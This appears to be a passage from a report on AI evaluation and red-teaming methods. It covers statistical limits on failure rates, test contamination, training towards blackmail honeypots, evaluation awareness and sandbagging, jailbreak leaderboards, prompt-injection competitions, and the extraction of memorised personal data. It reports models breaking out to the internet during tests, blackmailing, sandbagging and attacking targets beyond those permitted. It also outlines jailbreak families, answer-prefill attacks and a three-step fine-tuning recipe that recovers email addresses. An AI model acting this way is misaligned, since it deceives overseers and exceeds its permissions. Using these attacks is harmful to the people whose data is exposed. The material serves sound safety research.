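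Evaluators can sometimes report a result honestly without knowing both the false positive and false negative rates. AISI revised its automated monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor could still miss cases, AISI describes its counts as lower bounds.

Anthropic's search for break-ins during tests is a much larger example of how a judge can miss failures. An agent searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. It could not have found a break-in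 that left none of those signs, because Claude reviewed only the flagged transcripts.

### When no run fails

As the first section showed, 1,000 independent runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This is a 95% upper limit, and it assumes a perfect judge. For n runs, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

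If the judge misses some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is higher. When the judge flags nothing, the limit is about 0.33% if it catches 90% of failures and 0.6% if it catches half.

Repeating the same prompts can weaken the result much more. Suppose the 1,000 runs are 100 prompts run ten times each, and each prompt either always produces a failure or never does. The repeat runs then add no information, so n is 100 and the limit is about 3%.

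The limit also applies only to the kinds of situations that the evaluator sampled. If 5% of real requests are in a language that the test left out, and the model fails on a tenth of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%. More runs of the same test would lower the calculated limit without revealing these failures. Kutasov and colleagues described Claude Opus 4.5's 0% score on the honeypots as performance on their current tests, not as a guarantee of safety in every situation.

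### Test material in the training data

The web text in a model's training data can include published tests and discussions of them. A model that has memorised the solutions to a dangerous-capability test will look more capable than it is. In a propensity test, a model that has read about the blackmail scenario may give the answer that the discussion treats as correct, but still misbehave in a new situation.

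Kutasov and colleagues avoided the second problem by experimenting on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail test, so neither could have learned about it from pretraining. This solution does not work for models trained later.

Evaluators can also check for contamination by adapting the matched comparison used to detect memorised books. They write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones, keep them private and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If a model solves 60% of the published hacking tasks and 40% of the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation for the gap. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is difficult to ensure.

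### Training towards the test

A developer can spoil a test without training on its exact contents. Kutasov and colleagues demonstrated this by generating thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. Each scenario gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well, then measured its average misbehaviour on the three honeypots.

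| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions about honesty and accepted rules when generating the data, then removed the instructions before training. Examples of good behaviour alone had only a modest effect, but examples that also explained the reasons for it brought the rate close to zero.

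But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A low score on the blackmail test is reassuring only if a model with wider problems would probably have scored high. Once such a model has been trained to pass the test, its score no longer distinguishes it from a safe model.

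Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios similar to those used to test for blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from the training scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the conversations look quite unlike the honeypots. Training on this data lowered the honeypot score as much as training on the largest set of honeypot-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. An improvement is more likely to extend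 to new situations when the training does not resemble the test.

The experiment has some limits. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of the training data and selected those with the best honeypot scores, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. The audits cover only a limited list of problems, and the experiments used older and mostly smaller Claude models.

An outsider who sees only a model's final score cannot repeat this comparison. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Anthropic has said that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on such scenarios, so readers know which blackmail scores to distrust.

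### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests might behave well in them but differently after release. Awareness is verbalised when it appears in the model's written reasoning and unverbalised when it affects behaviour without appearing there.

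Some tests have already become uninformative because models say they might be in a test. According to the document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research received two early versions of the model in January 2026 and found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests. But Apollo did not expect to learn much from further testing, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

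By December, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the UK institute's tests, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better. The figure alone also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, because that would require knowing the rate on real tasks. A model that has the same suspicion in 96% of tests and 5% of real tasks can distinguish the two fairly well, but one that has it in 96% of both cannot.

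The figure makes good test results harder to interpret. An evaluator could look only at runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test, but that would leave about 40 of every 1,000 runs. If none of the 40 failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%, compared with 0.3% if none of the 1,000 failed. The 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, and in some of them the model might have been aware of the test without writing it down.

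To make tests more realistic, AISI has extended Petri, an open-source testing program, with a tool that simulates real deployment settings. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, which could reveal when a model recognises a test without saying so. Evaluators with this access can also change a model's internal activity during a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as evaluators did with Mythos Preview.

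A model's written reasoning remains one of the main sources of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that researchers learned much of what they know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, from this reasoning. It also notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to interfere with its own evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

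### From test results to a claim about risk

Companies use test results to support much broader claims. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. It covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

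Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown tendency to misbehave across most situations. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim, and only one is the result of its alignment tests. The others concern earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and how Anthropic trained the current models. Further claims are about whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

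METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

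These judgements are consistent because a model would cause a catastrophe only if it were both misaligned enough to try and capable enough to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests cannot rule out a 30% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, but that such a model would have only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The risk is then at most 0.03%, even with such weak alignment tests. If a later model's chance of succeeding were 20%, the risk could be as high as 6% with the same test results. METR's agreement therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models.

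Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's previous report said about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

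METR had much wider access to non-public data when it reviewed the automated research section of the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

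## How red-teaming searches for failures

The evaluations in the previous section put a model into situations that the evaluator wrote in advance. In red-teaming, testers search for new inputs that make the model fail, and they can change their approach after every attempt. Five choices define the search:

- the goal, such as obtaining instructions for a chemical weapon or a customer's address
- the access level, which may be a chat window, a programming interface that shows token probabilities, or the weights themselves
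- the budget, in attempts, working hours or money
- the generator, which is the person or program that produces the attempts
- the judge, which decides whether an attempt succeeded

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a large search that the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran in July 2026. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They could write every part of the model's input, including its standing instructions and invented earlier turns of the conversation. Their generator could combine 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, into more than 100 million possible attacks. The testing budget covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts.

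Red-teaming attacks are built from a few broad families of techniques. Some frame the request as part of a story or role-play, present it as a document to complete, or claim special authority. Others disguise the request through encoding or translation, or build up to it over several turns. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, such as programs that adjust a string of characters until the model complies. Another family is prompt injection, which attacks agents through the material they read.

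### People, programs and mixed teams

FAR.AI's results show how much expertise can add to red-teaming. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost estimate for the two models that did not break.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
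| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five fields, success rates with random search and with expert guidance had a correlation of 0.93. Random search could therefore identify weakly defended fields without expert guidance, but it greatly understated what a skilled attacker could do there.

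Public competitions bring in many more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep the user from noticing. A program usually checked the action, and a model judged the agent's final message. Participants found 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per attack, not counting their time or the cost of running the models.

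OpenAI has trained a model to do the same job. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) rewarded an attacking model for breaking a group of defending models, which were trained at the same time to resist it. They then tested the attacking model, GPT-Red, on scenarios from the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red could test an attack on the target and revise it before submitting, and it succeeded in far more scenarios than the human participants had. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

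Such contests are hard to score fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract beginners and repeat submissions, which lower the human average. Automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts than humans, so their success rate per attempt can look poor even when they find more failures per hour.

Automated and human red-teaming also have different strengths. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks generally did better on challenges that needed systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that needed creative reasoning. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an automated system that succeeded 75% of the time with attacks people had devised, 78% with attacks a model had proposed, and at least 82% with both.

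### Estimating coverage

Nobody can list every possible attack, so testers estimate indirectly how much they have missed. One way is to check whether new successes become rarer as testing continues. In the prompt-injection competition, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded copy counted as a new success, and participants may have been running out of new ideas even while the count kept rising.

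Testers can also combine the results of several searches. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tried three versions of one attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The best version worked on 69% of the requests, and at least one of the three worked on 88%. A tester who ran only the best version would have missed more than a fifth of the vulnerable requests.

The overlap between two independent teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses a model has. If one team finds 40 weaknesses, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found half of all weaknesses, its 50 are half of the total, which is therefore about 100. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

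### Success per attempt and success per target

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets, such as harmful requests, on which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a red team tries each of 100 requests 100 times, and 2% of attempts succeed on average. If every attempt has the same independent 2% chance, the expected success rate per request is 1 − 0.98^100, or 86.7%.

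Requests are seldom equally difficult, however. If request i has its own chance pᵢ, the expected rate per request is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^100 over all the requests. Three sets of requests with the same 2% average give very different results:

| Chance of success per attempt | Success rate per request after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% on all 100 requests | 86.7% |
| 100% on one request, 5% on 20, zero on 79 | 20.9% |
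| 100% on two requests, zero on 98 | 2% |

Attempts on any one request are still independent here, but attempts drawn from the whole set are not, because a success on one request makes success on the next attempt at that request more likely. For a given average, the rate per request is highest when all requests are equally difficult, so putting the average into the formula overstates the danger from simple repetition when difficulty varies. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than simple repetition, and the formula does not cover that case.

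Real requests vary widely in how likely an attack is to succeed on them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own probability of success per attempt, drawn from a smooth curve called a beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried this on an attack that succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests but never in 100 attempts for many others. The curve fitted badly, even with a separate group for requests on which the attack could never succeed.

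Published comparisons have mixed success rates from single attempts with success rates from many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which one attack on a Llama 2 model scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to another Llama 2 model, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%.

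Even a modest change in how much search is allowed can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that uses nested fiction. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points. After they limited both to five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack to a single line of search, it trailed by 50 points. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations keep each method's original search settings and so don't control for such differences. A success rate measured at one fixed limit can also fail to show how much effort an attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes two models with attack success rates of 100%, although one takes ten times as much computation to break.

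### Different judges, requests and safeguards

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more than the attack budget does. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They examined 50 answers from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

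In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. The judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Researchers often don't explain their choice of judge. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition.

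The more attempts a red team makes, the more likely the judge is to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. A team that counts an attack as successful if any answer is flagged could report a 63% success rate against a model that never failed.

The requests may not be harmful in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a benchmark had listed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activities, and found that answering would clearly have broken the policy in only one case.

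GPT-5.6's measured failure rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, none worked. New attacks by GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, in a test without the external safeguards that a real product would add. On other sets of attacks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest, the failure rate ranged from 11% to nearly 50%.

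### The study of 32 models

Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei published *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* in January 2026. It is one of the broadest comparisons of models under a single procedure. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts from five public collections, two of which included 56 jailbreak techniques, and made 4.6 million model calls.

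The researchers also added text that imitated the start of a model's reasoning, in a weaker and a stronger form. They placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the model's answer. A safety classifier judged each output nine times, and they used the majority verdict. For each model, they took the worst result on each of the five collections and averaged them, so the overall ranking compares the models' worst-case results.

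The position of the added text mattered most. Text at the end of the user's message raised the average success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, while text at the start of the model's answer raised it by 35 to 41. For one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to examine what the user writes, but not text that seems to be their own.

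This attack requires an interface that lets the user begin the model's answer, so the type of access also had a large effect on results for the commercial models. On one collection of requests, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of the unaltered requests through one interface and 40.6% through another.

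The three safest open models were, in order, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which reason before answering. Within most model families, the larger models were more vulnerable. The classifier is also a Qwen model, so its errors on each family would be worth checking.

The effect of reasoning depends partly on what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. For four models that can work with or without reasoning, the average rate of unsafe responses on one collection was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without it. Counting only the final answers lowers the rate with reasoning to 10.8%, which removes most of the gap.

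### Results from late 2026

Newer models also fail, though some rarely do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the company's public competitions. The latest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and included 24 models. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The range was 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The models, tasks and attackers all changed, so safeguards may have improved even though the ranges are similar. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the prompt-injection competition five times between early 2026 and August, with the UK and US government institutes as partners.

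Gray Swan also runs its own jailbreak tests. GPT-6.2 Astra failed to block 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of those for biological weapons. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards were far weaker. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that attackers with little skill succeeded against it 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

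Government testers also look for harmful behaviour that nobody requested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, when given a cybersecurity evaluation to complete, attacked simulated software outside the permitted targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the tests don't show whether the finished product would allow these attacks.

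Measuring how long a jailbreak takes can show progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. Davies, a researcher at the UK institute, said in an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that researchers there had jailbroken every system they tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

### Harmful answers and apparent leaks

A judge can usually recognise a harmful answer from its content. Working instructions for breaking into a computer, for example, are dangerous regardless of where the model learned them. Judging some answers takes expertise, though. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can check a piece of code may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

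Confirming an apparent leak requires evidence from outside the model's answer. A model can invent a phone number in the correct format, and if half of such numbers are in use, about half of the numbers it invents will belong to somebody. Strangers may then call the owner, which is a real harm, but the model has not leaked anything. Even when the model gives the right number for a person, the number may have come from one of the other sources described earlier, such as a web search or a guess.

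To prove that a model leaked a record from its training data, the tester has to find the record in that data and rule out that the model guessed it, or plant a canary before training starts. Outsiders can do neither with most commercial models. A black-box test, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, can therefore show that a chatbot disclosed personal details, as Novak's experiment did, but not that the model memorised them.

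Leaks from a model's context are much easier to verify, because the tester can supply the secret. In some of Wallace and colleagues' tasks, the target was told never to reveal a PIN, and a program could check whether it did. In others, the attacker tried to make an agent send out simulated private data. Such tests don't require access to training data and don't expose any real person's data.

When testers search for real personal data, each successful extraction creates another copy of it. They can reduce the harm by searching only for their own details or those of consenting volunteers. They can also check matches on their own computers and store only whether each one was correct. If they send the output to a commercial model for judging, they disclose the details to another company.

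Reporting a privacy leak is also more complicated than reporting a safety failure. After a safety test, testers mainly need to inform the developer, and Timm and colleagues privately gave the affected companies full transcripts. A leak also affects the person whose data was exposed, who took no part in the test and might want to change a phone number or ask for deletion. But a false match would alarm that person needlessly, and calling the leaked number uses the data again. Testers should therefore confirm the match first and, where possible, let an organisation that already holds the person's details lawfully contact them.

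### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the kind of attacker and the budget it tested. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, but it describes the result as "not a certificate of safety". If those attacks were a uniform sample of the 100 million possible combinations, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The search also excluded adaptive attacks, and a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would not have counted.

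Even so, the result is more useful than just reporting that testers found no failures, because FAR.AI published the number of attacks, the access they assumed and an estimated cost. A reader can compare the $14,000 estimate with what a particular attacker might spend. For human red teams, the equivalent would be the hours worked, the testers' experience and the number of attempts on each target.

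A developer could test whether a red team's search can find failures by giving the team a copy of the model with a planted weakness, without revealing what it is. A reader might initially think there is a 50% chance that the real model has a similar weakness. If the team finds 90% of planted weaknesses but none in the real model, the reader's estimate should fall to about 9%. If the team finds only 20% of planted weaknesses and again none in the real model, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. This calculation assumes that planted weaknesses are as hard to find as natural ones, which is difficult to arrange.

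FAR.AI's search had a weaker check of this kind, since the same set of attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks worked on those two models, but they might still miss the weaknesses of a better-defended one.

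## How later training changes what a model reveals

A red-team result applies to the version of the model that was tested. Developers often train the model further after the test, and many let customers fine-tune it. This later training can teach the model to withhold a person's address it memorised in pretraining. It can also make the model better at recalling the address, even if the new training data contains nothing about that person.

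### Stored, reachable and refused data

If a model has memorised an email address, whether a particular person can extract it depends on their access to the model, their prompts and the number of attempts they make. Post-training can change who can extract the address and whether the model refuses requests for it, even while the address stays stored in the weights.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows this with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in base and post-trained versions. The base model's output covered up to 92.0% of a book, with unbroken runs of up to 2,680 words. For the post-trained version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% for books by other authors. Coverage overstates memorisation, as explained earlier, but a run of 2,680 words cannot be a coincidence. Murakami's novels also could not have restored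 much of the other authors' text if post-training had erased it.

Refusals and recall also have separate effects on what a user sees. Suppose that a model refuses a share r of requests for an address, and that a share c of its other answers are correct. The share of requests that reveal the address is

(1 − r) × c.

If a model refuses 90% of requests for a person's address and gives the correct address in 20% of the rest, it reveals the address 2% of the time. Later training could raise this to 10% by lowering the refusal rate to 50%, or to 6% by making 60% of its answers correct. A test that counts only refusals would miss the second change.

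### Reinforcement learning and the Enron addresses

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) report a change of the second kind in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They trained three post-trained models on 1,052 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects and none containing email addresses. They then tested the models' recall of email addresses from the Enron emails.

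Their training method, GRPO, compares a model's answers to the same question. The model wrote 16 answers to each one. An answer that contained the correct string earned a reward of 1, any other non-empty answer earned 0.1, and an empty answer earned nothing. Training then encouraged or discouraged each answer according to its advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If two answers are right and 14 are wrong, each right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore mainly strengthens facts that the model can already recall some of the time.

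For the main test, Zhang and Mireshghallah chose 200 people from the Enron emails. They asked the models for each person's email address in five wordings, sampled ten answers to each wording and kept the best result. They left out addresses that follow an obvious pattern, such as a first name and surname separated by a full stop. In a second test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew.

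| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recalled | Real addresses in open lists | Refusal rate in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, went from 31 addresses to 74. It had the largest absolute gain in the main test, but the smallest model had the largest proportional gain, and the middle one gained most in the open lists. The models also differ in family and pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

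Zhang and Mireshghallah checked for guessing with 100 invented people, whose addresses combined part of a name with two digits. Recall of these decoys stayed at zero. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far below DeepSeek's gain of 21.5 percentage points but not far below Qwen3-8B's gain of 4.5. The decoys may also have been harder to guess than some real addresses. If Robert Smith's address began with "bob.smith", a model could guess it, but it would still pass the filter for obvious patterns.

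The open lists provide additional evidence because the prompt gives no name to build an address from, which avoids the main problem in the cue-controlled study by Luo and colleagues. Real addresses made up 82.0% of DeepSeek's lists before training and 82.2% afterwards, so the longer lists did not contain a larger share of invented addresses. A model could still produce a real address by combining a common name with Enron's usual format.

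The claim that the models retained their refusals is strictly true only of DeepSeek. Qwen3.5's refusal rate fell by more than two fifths, but this drop probably accounts for little of its extra recall. If its other answers had been no more accurate than before, recall would have risen from 0.050 to about 0.053 by the formula above, but it actually rose to 0.135. The estimate is rough because refusals may protect some people's addresses more than others', and one correct answer out of ten is enough to count as recall.

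The reward discouraged refusals, because a refusal earned 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess could earn 1. The refusal count relied on a list of phrases such as "I cannot", so it could miss a polite evasion. In the open lists, an empty answer could mean either a refusal or a lack of knowledge, so some of the increase there may come from greater willingness to answer.

For each model, the published result comes from the checkpoint with the highest recall. This exaggerates the gain, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. The training settings allow about 65 measurements per model. If DeepSeek's true recall had stayed at 15.5%, and each measurement had varied as much as a fresh sample of 200 people would, the highest of 65 would have been about 22%. Selection therefore cannot explain a result of 37%, but a typical checkpoint probably leaked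 less.

Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal information, yet their example is a question about a named person's birthday. The answer is public, but the question gives the model practice at supplying a personal detail when given a name, much as the address test requires. Training only on questions about chemistry or geography would show whether this practice matters. Comparing the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions would show whether reinforcement learning is responsible for the effect.

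All the addresses come from one public collection about one US company. Researchers have copied it for two decades, so models have probably memorised its addresses more thoroughly than one that appears on a single web page. The DeepSeek result still shows a gap in release testing for such heavily copied data, because a developer who checked only refusals would have seen no change while recall more than doubled.

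### Fine-tuning a model on its own guesses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, controlled what their models had seen. They taught models with up to 4 billion parameters pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails, then trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text, which reduced direct recall. Their attacker receives only the final model and has no real addresses to train it on. The attack has three steps:

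1. The attacker asks the model for many people's addresses and collects its answers, right or wrong.
2. The attacker keeps the 50 answers with the lowest average loss per token.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the model on these answers.

Fine-tuning each of six models on the 50 most probable of its own answers recovered 6 to 21 more of 100 target addresses. For GPT-2 Medium, the number recovered rose from 42 to 63. Choosing the 50 answers at random raised it to 53, so about half of the gain came from fine-tuning on the model's own answers and the rest from choosing the most probable ones.

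The most informative control used a matching copy of GPT-2 Medium that had never seen the 100 targets. This copy recovered 13 addresses both before and after Li and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning changes. Those 13 must be guesses, and the attack did not improve the model's guessing. The extra 21 addresses therefore depended on earlier exposure. This is stronger evidence than the decoys in the reinforcement-learning study provide, because both models are tested on the same targets.

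Fine-tuning seems to have restored the model's tendency to answer a name with an address, more than it taught the model any particular address. The attack worked just as well when Li and colleagues shuffled the questions so that names and answers no longer matched, but not when they replaced the questions with a generic one. When they used only people outside the original data, GPT-2 Medium still reached 57, and none of the generated answers matched a target address.

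The attack recovered much less when the addresses bore no relation to the names. It also recovered almost nothing extra after unlearning with negative preference optimisation. The figure rose from 71.0% to 71.3% with a moderate version of the unlearning and stayed at 32.0% with a stronger one. The addresses may still have been in the model, because fine-tuning on real facts restored most of the unlearned knowledge in Deeb and Roger's experiment, and this attacker had no real facts to use.

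### Books after fine-tuning

Commercial models also recall more text after fine-tuning, but how much more is disputed. Cooper cites an earlier experiment that recovered passages of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it. Cooper objected to the coverage figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* partly because the study did not report the length of the matching passages.

A revised version of the paper now breaks coverage down by run length. When models were fine-tuned on Murakami's work and tested on books by other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered text, and runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6%, so the models reproduced only about 3% of an average book in these long runs. Some cases were much higher. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

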